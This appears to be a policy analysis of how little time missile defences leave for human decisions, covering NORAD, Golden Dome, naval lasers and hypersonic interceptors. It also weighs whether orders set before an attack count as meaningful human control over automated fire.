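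Canada runs the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) jointly with the United States, and the American general who heads NORAD also heads Northern Command. A NORAD witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that NORAD handles the missile warning but Northern Command alone handles the intercept (openparliament.ca). Canadians stay in the room but have "no voice" in whether to fire. NORAD then takes over again and watches for objects re-entering the atmosphere; if none appear, the intercept probably worked. This check comes less than a minute before impact, too late for another shot.

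### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

American presidents have delegated a more dangerous version of this decision before. In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against Soviet bombers, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. War plans called for thousands of air-defence weapons (National Security Archive, 2010).

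Eisenhower kept control over the authority he delegated to use nuclear weapons. *NSC 5602/1*, a security policy paper of the period posted on the website The President and the Bomb, reads: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." Under a February 1957 draft on the same site, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, commanders had to report any use to the president immediately.

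Eisenhower later extended delegation beyond air defence. In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, which the State Department has published with cuts, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States and its forces. They could do so only if "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly ruled out something that censors have removed, presumably a decision by the president. The memorandum left the earlier air-defence authorisation unchanged.

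The comparison with today is imperfect. A bomber flying at 900 km/h needs more than three hours to cover 3,000 km, so Eisenhower delegated the decision even though there was much more time to consult than there is against a missile. He probably did so because an attack might have killed him or cut his communications, and today's commanders could face the same problem. Modern midcourse interceptors destroy their targets by collision and carry no nuclear explosive, so firing one by mistake would do far less direct harm than firing a nuclear one.

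The Archive first requested Eisenhower's instructions in 1993, and the government released them in 2001, more than 40 years after he issued them. The lack of published conditions for today's interceptors is therefore not evidence that none exist.

### Boost-phase intercept leaves almost no time

A boost-phase interceptor can hit a missile before it releases its warheads or decoys, but the whole engagement must finish before the rocket burns out.

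The American Physical Society's 2003 study found that an interceptor would have less than 170 seconds to reach a liquid-fuelled missile and less than 120 seconds to reach a solid-fuelled one, according to Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits on boost phase missile defense*. The defence could therefore fire only once. The study group doubted that boost-phase defence was feasible even against solid-fuelled missiles using 40-year-old technology, and warned that North Korea and Iran might have solid-fuelled missiles within a decade. In the society's 2025 model, the Hwasong-18 burns for 170 seconds, 119 seconds less than the Hwasong-15. A shorter burn slightly helps midcourse defence, which gets a predictable track sooner, but removes most of the time available for boost-phase defence.

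A talk at a meeting of the society, *The "Golden Dome"*, put numbers on the delays before launch. Even an automatic system probably could not fire until 45 seconds after a solid-fuelled rocket ignites. It would usually need another 30 seconds or more to determine whether the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack trajectory. Against the Hwasong-18, that leaves

$$170 - 45 - 30 = 95 \text{ s}$$

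for the interceptor to reach it. The 30 seconds have to cover all the judging, by machines and people together. An officer at a console, who by the earlier estimate needs roughly 8 to 23 seconds to understand an ambiguous situation and choose, might just manage. There is no time to consult anyone elsewhere. The officer would also have to decide before the rocket's path shows where it will land, and some rockets carry satellites.

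Allowing more time for the decision requires more interceptors in orbit. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most interceptors are out of reach at any moment. The absentee ratio is the number in orbit divided by the number within reach. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), an analysis from the American think tank FPRI, counts decision delays as part of the "release time", which shortens the interceptor's flight and so reduces its reach.

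With 30 seconds for assessment and one interceptor per missile, the talk estimated that defending the continental United States against a single solid-fuelled missile would take 4,000 interceptors in orbit. Ten missiles launched together would take 40,000. A simple calculation shows what further delay would cost. If an interceptor flies at a steady speed, the distance it can cover is proportional to its flight time, and the area it can protect is proportional to the square of that distance. For $x$ extra seconds of deliberation, the number needed against one Hwasong-18 is then about

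$$N = 4{,}000\left(\frac{95}{95-x}\right)^2.$$

Ten extra seconds raise it to 5,000, 30 seconds to 8,500, and a one-minute phone call to about 29,000. The increase would be even steeper for real interceptors, because they first have to accelerate.

### Human authority in Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the layered homeland defence that President Trump ordered, may include interceptors in orbit. By May 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, was speaking of the interceptors only conditionally, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026). In August he said that 12 competing companies had passed the first of four milestones, and that the Pentagon would decide on production only after industry had shown that the interceptors were feasible (Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone*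 (2026)). The Space Force's Space Systems Command plans a demonstration by 2028 and wants artificial intelligence integrated with the interceptors because the threats move so fast.

Officials have talked more about automation than about who may order a shot. Defense One (2025) reported that in August 2025 they gave no details of what AI-enabled fire control would mean in practice. Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", or from approver to supervisor. According to Defense Daily, Guetlein wants to let operators choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated". He expects them to move towards full automation as the fight speeds up.

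Guetlein also told senators in April 2026 that Golden Dome would automate the defence and use artificial intelligence to find better fire-control solutions. According to the transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), senators asked about cost, funding, deterrence and cyber security, but nobody asked who could order an intercept.

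Northern Command will probably also hold the authority to order intercepts under Golden Dome. Its commander, General Gregory Guillot, has activated Joint Task Force Gold as the operational arm for Golden Dome, according to the Department of War (2026). But putting one headquarters in charge does not settle whether a general, an officer at a console or a computer program will release a particular interceptor.

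Guetlein's adjustable setting makes sense for midcourse interceptors, whose operators have minutes. For boost-phase interceptors, the "none" setting would make them nearly useless, so the important decision is who may select automatic mode and when. Changing the setting during an attack is also risky, because an officer may lose track of what the system will do by itself, as in the 2003 Patriot accident that destroyed an American F-18.

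### Arguments about delegating the order

Supporters of pre-delegation start from the deadline. If the commander needs permission and cannot reach anyone within four minutes, the missile gets through to Honolulu without a shot. They add that a wasted interceptor costs far less than a lost city. Let $q$ be the probability that the object is a weapon heading for a city, $k$ the chance that a salvo destroys it, $L$ the harm from losing the city and $C$ the harm from firing at something harmless. Firing is then the better choice if

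$$qkL > (1-q)\,C.$$

If $k$ is 0.9 and a mistaken salvo does a thousandth of the harm of a lost city, the commander should fire even if the threat has only a 0.12 percent chance of being real. On those numbers, a call to Washington would hardly ever change the decision.

Wasting interceptors does some harm, because a salvo of four or five uses about a tenth of the stock of 44. An enemy could send decoys first to exploit a commander who fires at nearly everything. But this alone would not raise the threshold for firing much.

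The main objection is that $C$ could be enormous if Russia or China mistook the interceptors for an attack. The shortest path from North Korea to Boston crosses Siberia and the Arctic, so interceptors launched from Alaska to meet a missile early would fly towards the far north, where Russia watches for American missiles. If a mistaken launch had a 1 percent chance of starting a war that destroyed 100 cities, $C$ would equal $L$, and the commander should fire only if the threat were more likely real than not. If the chance of war were 1 in 10,000, a probability of just over 1 percent that the threat was real would justify firing.

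The case for consulting the president therefore depends heavily on the risk that Russia or China would mistake the interceptors for an attack, a risk nobody can estimate well. It is probably lower when a real rocket has just left North Korea, because Russia's own warning satellites should detect that launch too. It would be higher if the United States fired at a false track and Russian officers detected only the American rockets. A president who takes part in the decision can also have someone warn Moscow or Beijing, which may be more useful than a second opinion on the radar data.

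The objection is stronger for boost-phase weapons, because a hit may stop the rocket without destroying the warhead, which then falls short of its target. A warhead moving at 5 km/s when the rocket stops could travel about another 3,200 km. On the path to Boston, it would come down in north-eastern Russia. An officer or a program with 30 seconds to judge the launch would also have to decide whether to risk a nuclear warhead landing in another country.

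Critics also fear that pre-delegation takes away from elected leaders a decision that could lead to war. The president can still set the conditions for an intercept and withdraw them, as a ship's captain does with standing orders, so civilian control can survive. That control is weaker if the president approved the conditions years ago or never understood how the automatic modes work. Congress could check in a closed session when the president approved the conditions and whether the president understands the automatic modes, without revealing the conditions to an enemy.

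A conditional rule would address much of the dispute over midcourse intercepts. The commander would have to keep trying to reach the defence secretary or the president, and could fire without their approval only at the last possible launch time. Against a missile heading for Boston, this would allow time for a discussion, though waiting the full 21 minutes would give up the second round. For Hawaii, it would allow one short call. A boost-phase interceptor leaves no time for a call, so the president would have to decide before any missile launch whether an officer or a program may fire it.

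## Whether lasers and faster interceptors return time to people

In the Honolulu example, the interceptor's flight takes 12 of the 23 minutes, so an interceptor 10 percent faster would give the commander roughly one more minute. A warship would gain much less. In the sea-skimming example, an interceptor that meets the missile 2 km from the ship flies for 2.2 seconds, so a faster weapon could save at most 2.2 seconds on a single last-moment shot.

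A faster interceptor shortens only the fly-out time in the budget equation. A laser removes the fly-out time, since light covers 2 km in seven millionths of a second, but it has to hold its beam on one spot until the missile fails, a period engineers call the dwell time. Neither weapon extends the radar horizon, so neither lets the crew detect the missile earlier, as a raised or distant sensor does.

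### The seconds each weapon returns

A laser can disable a target "within seconds", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026), which gives no exact figure. Suppose the dwell time $\tau$ is 5 seconds. The beam has to finish its work before the missile comes within the safe distance, so the dwell time replaces the fly-out time:

$$B_{\text{laser}} = \frac{R-d}{v} - \tau - M.$$

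The table applies this to the sea-skimming example and adds an interceptor that averages 1,800 m/s instead of 900. Every row assumes a machine delay of 10 seconds, and the two-shot rows include 3 seconds to check the result of the first shot.

| Weapon | Budget at 300 m/s | Budget at 850 m/s | Budget at 1,700 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor at 900 m/s, one shot | 73 s | 18 s | 3 s |
| Interceptor at 1,800 m/s, one shot | 74 s | 19 s | 4 s |
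| Laser, 5 s dwell | 70 s | 15 s | 0 s |
| Laser, 1 s dwell | 74 s | 19 s | 4 s |
| Interceptor at 900 m/s, two shots in sequence | 66 s | 8 s | None |
| Interceptor at 1,800 m/s, two shots in sequence | 69 s | 13 s | None |

The laser with a 5-second dwell time leaves the crew almost 3 seconds less than the ordinary interceptor does, because it has to start earlier. It would leave them as much time as the interceptor if its dwell time were 2.2 seconds, or if it cut the machine delay by 2.8 seconds, which is conceivable because there is no launcher to ready.

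Against a missile flying at 850 m/s, doubling the interceptor's speed gives people about one more second if the ship fires once, and about five more if it fires two shots in sequence. The second interceptor needs less time to reach the 2 km limit, so the first intercept can happen nearer the ship, and the first interceptor covers that shorter distance at twice the speed. The gain on two shots raises the time for a human decision from 8 seconds, when an officer has very little chance of sorting out an ambiguous track, to 13, when there is some chance. Against the Mach 5 missile, a second shot is still impossible unless the machine delay also falls to 5 seconds, which would leave people only one second.

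Lasers compare better with interceptors at longer distances. An interceptor at 900 m/s takes 5 seconds to fly 4.5 km, so a 5-second beam that could destroy the missile farther out than that would save time. But the Congressional Research Service expects naval lasers to work at about one mile, and perhaps eventually a few miles. To finish by the time the missile is 2 km away, the beam has to start when the missile is 3.5 km away at 300 m/s, 6.3 km away at 850 m/s and 10.5 km away at 1,700 m/s. The table's laser budgets for the two faster missiles are therefore generous.

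More power shortens the dwell time. If the missile fails after absorbing a fixed amount of energy, a laser five times as powerful needs 1 second instead of 5, which makes it as quick as the faster interceptor. The actual gain is probably smaller because the beam heats the air it passes through, and the hot air spreads the beam. This effect, called thermal blooming, increases with power and is worst when a missile flies straight at the ship, because the beam then stays in the same column of air. A sea-skimmer attacking the ship flies this way, but most laser tests have used targets that cross in front of the weapon. Rain and fog can stop a laser from working at all.

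A laser also engages one target at a time. Suppose it has a range of 10 km and takes 3 seconds to move to the next target. If several missiles arrive together at 300 m/s, they take 27 seconds to get from 10 km to 2 km away, long enough for the laser to destroy three. At 850 m/s it can destroy only one, and at 1,700 m/s it can't destroy any.

### What lasers have shot down

| System | Range | Target | Outcome |
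|---|---|---|---|
| HELIOS (US), on the destroyer USS Preble | Not disclosed | Drones | At least one downed in 2024 and four in autumn 2025 |
| DragonFire (UK), test range in the Hebrides | Not given | Drones capable of 650 km/h | Downed |
| Iron Beam (Israel), on land | About 10 km | Rockets, mortar shells and drones | Downed in tests; an interim version downed drones in combat |
| Layered Laser Defense (US), on land | Not given | Drone imitating a subsonic cruise missile | Downed in February 2022 |

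None of these lasers is publicly known to have stopped a fast anti-ship missile or a ballistic missile. In an American test in 2010, a far larger chemical laser carried in a Boeing 747 destroyed a ballistic missile soon after launch, but the Pentagon later ended that programme.

The 60-kilowatt HELIOS laser had struggled to reach full power and did so only shortly before the four-drone test, according to Defense Daily's *HELIOS Shipboard Laser System Successfully Tested In Counter-UAS Uses*. The test result can't be used to calculate how much time the laser would leave for a human decision. TWZ's *USS Preble Used HELIOS Laser To Zap Four Drones In Expanding Testing* reports that nobody has disclosed how long each drone took to disable, how quickly the laser moved to the next one, or how the drones were flying.

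The British trials used faster drones, according to Defence Equipment and Support's *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones*. The drones flew at up to 650 km/h, or about 180 m/s, which is still well below the 300 m/s of the slowest missile in the example. Britain plans to have DragonFire on a destroyer by 2027, and Calibre Defence's *More lasers* reports that three more ships will follow.

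Iron Beam has the clearest combat record. TWZ's *Israel’s Iron Beam Laser Air Defense System Has Downed Enemy Drones* describes how an interim version shot down Hezbollah drones. The manufacturer delivered the first full system to the Israeli military in December 2025. CTech's *Israel’s laser defense revolution* gives its range as 10 km. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Israel’s Laser Air Defense Revolution* explains that Iron Beam supplements the interceptors Israel uses against rockets, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, but does not replace any of them.

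The laser test closest to what a ship would face took place in New Mexico in 2022. The Office of Naval Research's *Navy Conducts Historic Test of New Laser Weapon System* calls the target, a high-speed drone, a surrogate cruise missile. An account quoted by the Congressional Research Service describes it as "flying by", which suggests it was crossing rather than approaching head-on. Interceptors passed a much harder test in March 2023, when two American warships fired SM-2 missiles at a supersonic sea-skimming target off Virginia and destroyed it, according to TWZ.

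Stopping real anti-ship missiles will take more power than HELIOS has. The Congressional Research Service says that lasers of 300 to 600 kilowatts, particularly at the upper end, could counter at least some anti-ship cruise missiles. The US Navy wants two such lasers on a proposed battleship that it would not order until about 2030. *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet* (Keller, 2026) reports that the Navy's newest destroyers have no electricity to spare because their radar uses it. The Navy's 2022 laser roadmap listed defence against anti-ship cruise missiles as a future capability. The 2024 version left it out, but the Navy is still paying for tests against imitation missiles.

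### Interceptors for hypersonic targets

The SM-6, which American destroyers already carry, is the furthest along. In March 2024 one intercepted a medium-range ballistic missile target near the end of its flight, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *MDA, Navy Conducts Successful Intercept with SM-6; Advances collaboration with Australia* (2024). A year later, the destroyer USS Pinckney tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target off Hawaii, but its crew only simulated the shot, as TWZ's *SM-6 Missile Closer To Proving Hypersonic Weapon Intercept Capability* reports. The Missile Defense Agency planned a live intercept of that type of target for a later test, FTM-43. The agency has also certified the upgraded SM-6 for defence against hypersonic weapons, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Missile Defense Agency certifies SM-6 Sea-Based Terminal system upgrade*. A simulated engagement can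 show that the ship's radar and software produce a firing solution in time, but not that the interceptor could follow the target's final turn.

The other projects are still designs. The Glide Phase Interceptor, which the United States and Japan are developing in equal shares, would launch from a destroyer on a three-stage rocket and hit a glider before its final dive, according to Naval News' *U.S.-Japan GPI Workshare Revealed*. In April 2026 the Missile Defense Agency added $475 million to speed up the work. The Defense Post reports that the contract is worth $1.31 billion and is due to be completed in June 2028. Northrop Grumman, the maker, is supposed to have reached the preliminary design review by then, which comes before detailed design and production.

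Europe has two competing hypersonic interceptor projects, HYDIS and HYDEF. MBDA, the missile company that leads HYDIS, had settled on a concept for the interceptor by July 2026, according to *Europe’s Hydis project settles on concept for hypersonic interceptor* (Defense News, 2026). It plans to fly a demonstrator before the end of 2029 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *MBDA plans to fly ‘fat’ hypersonic interceptor demonstrator before end-2029*). HYDEF finished its first stage in October 2026 and aims for a demonstrator in 2030. According to *Europe’s HYDEF Hypersonic Interceptor Program Completes First Stage* (Satam, 2026), HYDEF's critical technologies have reached at least readiness level 3, which roughly means that a concept has worked in the laboratory.

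The European Union will give its next €100 million to only one of the two, and the decision was due in late November, according to InternetUA's *Європа створює ракету HYDIS для знищення гіперзвукової зброї* (2026). HYDIS production could start in the first half of the 2030s. In 2024, MBDA was aiming to have it in service around 2035 (Janes' *OCCAR and MBDA sign HYDIS concept phase contract*). The dates for all these projects depend on tests that have not happened yet, and a delay of some years would be normal for such a programme.

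When a battery is defending itself against a glider, the seconds saved by a faster interceptor matter only if detection is late. In the earlier battery example, the interceptor took 17 seconds to fly 30 km. One twice as fast would take 8. The time saved would add little to a budget of 185 seconds, but it would raise the shortest budget in that example from about 25 seconds to about 33.

A faster interceptor also lets the crew wait for a better track before launching, and its shorter flight gives the target less time to swerve. MBDA's Lionel Mazenq told reporters that even a small manoeuvre at 30 to 45 km altitude can shift the intercept point by tens or hundreds of kilometres. The shift grows with the square of the time available. A glider that turns at 1 g for 100 seconds ends up 49 km to the side, but in 50 seconds it moves only 12 km.

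### A wider area, a longer look or a second shot

The companies building glide-phase interceptors mostly promise more distance from the threat. Northrop Grumman's Wendy Williams said the weapon adds "standoff", in a statement quoted in Defence Connect's *US Missile Defense Agency selects Northrop Grumman for hypersonic glide phase interceptor*. Army Recognition's *U.S. Speeds Up $1.3B Glide Phase Interceptor* likewise says it should widen the defended area and reduce the need for last-chance shots.

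Intercepting a missile farther away leaves less time to decide. Suppose a ship's radar detects a glider 800 km away, and both the glider and the interceptor average 3 km/s. Allowing 10 seconds for machine delay, the crew has almost four minutes to decide when intercepting the glider 30 km from the ship, but less than one minute when intercepting it at 300 km. Each extra kilometre of reach shortens the decision time by two thirds of a second, half because the glider has to be met sooner and half because the interceptor flies farther. A very fast interceptor used at long range may therefore leave people with less time than a slower one that defends only the ship, unless remote sensors supply the track earlier.

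There is less evidence that anyone intends to give crews more time to examine a target, though lasers can give them a better view of it. A laser weapon needs a good telescope to aim, and the Navy designed HELIOS to identify targets and assess damage as well as to shoot. Even a laser too weak to harm a ballistic missile could help by tracking and imaging it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers for Surface, Air, and Missile Defense* (2015).

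Such a picture could save more time than the beam does. An airliner with a 35 m wingspan, flying towards the ship from 20 km away, spans 1.75 milliradians. A telescope that resolves details down to 0.05 milliradians would show it 35 picture elements wide, enough to make out wings and engines. An officer could recognise it at a glance, instead of waiting the roughly 20 seconds a radar may need to show whether it is climbing. Cloud or fog would remove this advantage.

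An officer can also switch off a laser partway through the dwell time, whereas few crews can recall an interceptor. The officer can therefore use the first seconds of a laser shot for a last check. But the beam can permanently blind people at much greater distances than it can damage an aircraft, so a mistaken shot at an airliner might injure its pilots before anyone stopped it.

The figures for sea-skimming missiles favour using the time saved for a second shot, but developers of hypersonic defences do not count on having one. MBDA's experts said the window against hypersonic targets is short and there is "no chance to re-engage the target", according to EDR Magazine's *MBDA details the HYDIS² hypersonic defence system programme* (2023). The Department of War reported that in an SM-6 test against a ballistic target, the ship fired two interceptors in a single salvo. Both choices are consistent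 with the arithmetic for very fast missiles, where waiting to see the first result takes more time than a faster interceptor saves.

A laser could serve as the second shot without any wait. Each burst costs only a few dollars, so the crew can fire the laser at the missile while the interceptor is still flying towards it. If the missile is travelling at 850 m/s and one order covers both weapons, the crew has 15 seconds to decide, compared with 8 seconds for two interceptors fired in sequence. This works only if the laser can destroy the missile from 6.3 km away, and no navy has demonstrated a laser that powerful.

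Existing lasers may give crews more time indirectly, by saving interceptors. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's top officer, wants lasers to take over close-in defence so that ships can fill more of their launch cells with offensive weapons. *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) reports that he based his case on the threat of cheap drones in a September 2026 directive. If a ship's laser deals with the drones and the captain keeps the saved interceptors for defence, the crew can fire two at each missile instead of one at a time. At 850 m/s, a salvo of two leaves 17 seconds for the decision, 9 more than shoot-look-shoot. The crew doesn't gain this time if the Navy fills those cells with strike missiles, as Caudle proposes.

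## Whether a decision made before the attack counts as human control

Lasers and faster interceptors add only a second or so to the decision on a single last-moment shot, so some missiles will go on leaving people less time than a considered judgement takes. Critics of automated weapons conclude that nobody controls the firing in those cases. Their argument from speed has three premises:

1. A use of force is under human control only if a person judges that particular engagement.
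2. Such a judgement takes some minimum time.
3. Some engagements leave less time than that.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject or narrow a premise.

### Testing the premises

An officer needs roughly 8 to 23 seconds to understand an ambiguous track and choose, so the 3 seconds that a Mach 5 sea-skimmer leaves are too few. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes this inherent shortage of time from an induced one, which an organisation creates through its own pace. Its example of an induced shortage comes from press reports about Israeli target lists in Gaza, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The shortage was also partly induced for the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, which had about a minute but had learned in training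 to fire early. Commanders can fix an induced shortage of this kind by telling crews to wait.

The minimum time a person needs to decide is short for an ordinary attack and long for a puzzling one. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that training can speed up the use of rules of thumb but not reflective reasoning. The argument therefore covers only engagements with very fast missiles, late detections or puzzling tracks.

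Most of the disagreement is about whether control requires a judgement on each engagement. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, says it does, and asks for "sufficient time for deliberation on the nature of the target". DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, disagrees in *The End of the Loop*. He argues that people control a system if they can understand and shape its outcomes, even if they do not control each one. He compares them to a conductor, who controls an orchestra without playing every instrument.

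The comparison to a conductor works better for a long series of engagements than for a single one. A conductor who hears a wrong note can correct the players in the next bar, and DiNapoli's supervisor of a drone swarm can correct the swarm after some drones misbehave. Neither can undo the first mistake, which on a warship may mean shooting down an airliner.

### Control through earlier choices

Lena Trabucco, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, opens with an imagined drone strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, one second before its best opportunity ends, and six noncombatants die. Someone had already decided that the drone could fire without the operator's answer, and asking only whether the operator had control overlooks that decision. Trabucco looks for control at three stages: design, operational planning and the engagement. The planning stage includes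 the choice of where to use the weapon, and she notes that using it in most parts of the sea puts civilians at less risk than using it in a city.

She rejects the demand that a person take a positive action before each attack, because it would lose the advantage of a fast machine. That is a serious drawback, but it doesn't show that people keep control without such an action. She also doubts that supervision alone amounts to control, since people struggle to keep up with a fast system or to stay alert beside an idle one. She does not claim that the three stages always add up to control.

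DiNapoli is more confident. He argues that less human involvement at one stage requires more at the others, and that careful design and testing can keep even a fully automatic system under control. His example is C-RAM, a defence against incoming rockets and shells, whose software applies judgements that engineers made earlier. He acknowledges that the International Committee of the Red Cross is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon fires.

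Devitt proposes recording the earlier decision in a document she calls an advance control directive. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients write down which treatments they want in case they later cannot decide. A commander would work through fast engagements in a simulation slow enough for a person to follow, and then set out what the system may do. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the expected conditions, the authorised missions, the commander's attitude to risk and who is responsible for what. Devitt argues that the commander is responsible only if they decided freely, were capable of the task and had all the relevant facts.

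Devitt warns, citing extensive evidence, that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. The comparison is also weaker because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of other people, who may be aboard passing aircraft.

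### A captain's order an hour before the attack

A hypothetical warship captain expects missiles within the hour. The captain authorises the system to fire automatically for 30 minutes, within a 60-degree sector and out to 30 km, at objects flying below 50 m and closing on the ship faster than 600 m/s. Firing at anything slower or higher needs an officer's approval. These limits are illustrative.

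The order relies mainly on its speed limit to separate missiles from crewed aircraft. No crewed aircraft flies faster than that limit just above the sea, so the machine decides when time is short and the object's identity is clear. People still decide about slower objects, which are harder to identify but usually allow more time.

The captain's knowledge of the sky goes out of date quickly. If the captain knows of every crewed aircraft out to a distance $L$, the system may fire out to a distance $r$, and an aircraft flies at speed $w$, no unknown aircraft can come within range for

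$$t = \frac{L-r}{w}.$$

If defenders have a clear picture out to 300 km, an airliner flying at 250 m/s comes within range 18 minutes after they first detect it. A jet flying at 300 m/s and an altitude of 100 m crosses the horizon of a 20 m antenna only 60 km away, and comes within range 100 seconds later. Neither time applies to an aircraft that takes off nearby.

An airliner that will pass the ship in an hour may still be 900 km away or parked at a gate, so a captain giving an order an hour ahead cannot rely on what the radar shows. The captain has to rely on flight schedules and the plans of friendly forces, renew the order often, or choose engagement criteria that no crewed aircraft can meet. A ship's order also needs an expiry time and conditions that cancel it, but Devitt's list of a directive's contents has no separate entry for either.

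### What past shootdowns show

Bode and Watts count limits on time, place and target as part of human control, but argue that such limits cannot make up for an operator whose role at the moment of firing is only nominal. In their view, an operator must understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation and be able to question the machine's choice. They argue that decades of automation have gradually eroded those conditions and made the operator's part in specific decisions "meaningless".

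Their cases support some of this. The crew of the Vincennes had four minutes between the Iranian airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the captain was told that it was descending. The system had also changed the airliner's track number without the captain's knowledge, and the old number then belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data and held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Only one of the two captains judged the aircraft correctly in those four minutes, so time alone does not secure human control.

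In January 2020, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1, a short-range missile battery, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people aboard. The crew had received warnings of cruise missiles, could not reach its superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran said an operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the battery was in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would not have confused them. If they are right, a narrow rule written in advance would have spared the airliner that a person chose to shoot down. But a careless rule could have been just as deadly, since in automatic mode the Tor-M1 reportedly targets everything it does not recognise as friendly.

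The Tornado was lost after it met the Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which shows that the fault can lie in a decision made before the attack. Designers draw such criteria broadly because a narrow profile can miss a missile that flies slightly slower or arrives from an unexpected angle. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war destroyed friendly aircraft.

Bode and Watts picked these incidents because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often an operator stops a bad shot or how often automatic fire works as intended. But they are evidence that a captain who sets limits without understanding how the system will apply them controls when the system is on but not what it will do.

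### Different levels of control for different targets

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) reject a single standard for all weapons. In their model, states would have to agree on every exception to a strict default, using if-then rules about what the weapon attacks, where, and how it works.

| Task | Least human control the model accepts |
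|---|---|
| Default for all weapons | A person selects each target, perhaps from a program's suggestions |
| Attack on targets that people chose during planning | A person approves each attack |
| Fire at people or crewed vehicles where no civilians are present | A person approves each attack |
| Purely defensive fire at objects with nobody aboard | A person supervises and can veto |

They say limits set in advance are enough by themselves only if the time and area are so tight that the choice of target can be traced to a person. A salvo fired at one particular line of enemy tanks meets this standard, but a missile that searches a box on the map for a target does not. The British air force had its Brimstone missile modified for Afghanistan because the version that searched for its own targets did not fit the rules of engagement there.

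Formally, the ship's automatic mode needs only a supervisor with a veto. But nobody can weigh a veto in three seconds, so against the fastest missiles the captain's order has to meet the stricter condition on time and area. The 30-minute order plausibly meets it, but an order to fire at anything unidentified for a whole deployment does not.

Another weakness of the model is that it sets the level of control by what the target is, and in the worst accidents the crew misidentified the target. A cautious navy would fix this by requiring approval whenever a track could be a crewed aircraft.

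### What current rules ask

The American directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no minimum time and does not require the judgement to come during the attack. DiNapoli notes that the 2023 version also requires rigorous testing and displays that trained operators can readily understand, which means much of the control it requires comes before any attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the 2012 version barred supervised defences from selecting humans as targets but allowed senior officials to override the policy.

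Ballistic missile defence has a separate rule. According to Bode and Watts, since 1987 US law has allowed lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined "affirmative decision". Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents, thinks the law has hardly affected how such systems are built or used.

The five-second proposal exempts defences against incoming missiles, so it might not make a crew wait if they mistake an airliner for a missile, as the crew that shot down Flight 752 reportedly did.

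### A test for standing decisions

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human involved to catch failures that would hit civilians, to be answerable for war crimes, and to ensure that a moral agent decides whether to take a life. Destroying a missile takes no life directly because nobody is aboard, so the case for having a human judge each engagement is weak for missiles but strong for crewed aircraft. The moral risk of automatic missile defence therefore comes mostly from mistaking an aircraft for a missile.

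That risk grows the longer the order is in force. If 20 crewed aircraft pass through the sector each hour and one in 10,000 meets the conditions for firing, the chance of firing on at least one is 0.1 percent over 30 minutes and 76 percent over 30 days.

A standing decision can reasonably count as human control over an engagement if, for every fact that would have changed the captain's mind, the captain knew it when giving the order, the system can check it before firing, or someone can learn it in time to suspend the order. In practice, the captain must be able to foresee what kinds of object can meet the limits, who else will be in the area, whether the sensors and friend-or-foe equipment will work, and whether the reason for firing will still hold.

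The table applies this test to the captain's order and to a broader order that allows fire at unidentified tracks moving at 500 knots (257 m/s) or more. The broader order is modelled on the Ship Self-Defense System's sample form.

| Late fact | Captain's narrow order | Broader order |
|---|---|---|
| The missile weaves | Covered, since the captain would still fire | Covered |
| An airliner with a dead transponder passes in a strong tailwind | Covered, since the limits exclude it | Not covered |
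| A friendly jet returns low with faulty friend-or-foe equipment | Covered, since an officer must approve | Not covered |
| The radar reports a false speed or height | Not covered without a second sensor | Not covered without a second sensor |
| A ceasefire begins | Covered only if someone suspends the order in time | Covered only if someone suspends the order in time |

An order given before the attack cannot fully resolve what to do about a subsonic object that the radar first detects 7.5 km away. The object could be a missile or a low-flying jet, and an officer has about six seconds to decide. The ship may kill a friendly pilot if the captain has allowed automatic fire, but if the captain has required approval, a missile may hit while the officer is still identifying it. The captain can choose beforehand which risk to run and can answer for that choice, but nobody will have judged whether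 this particular object is a missile.
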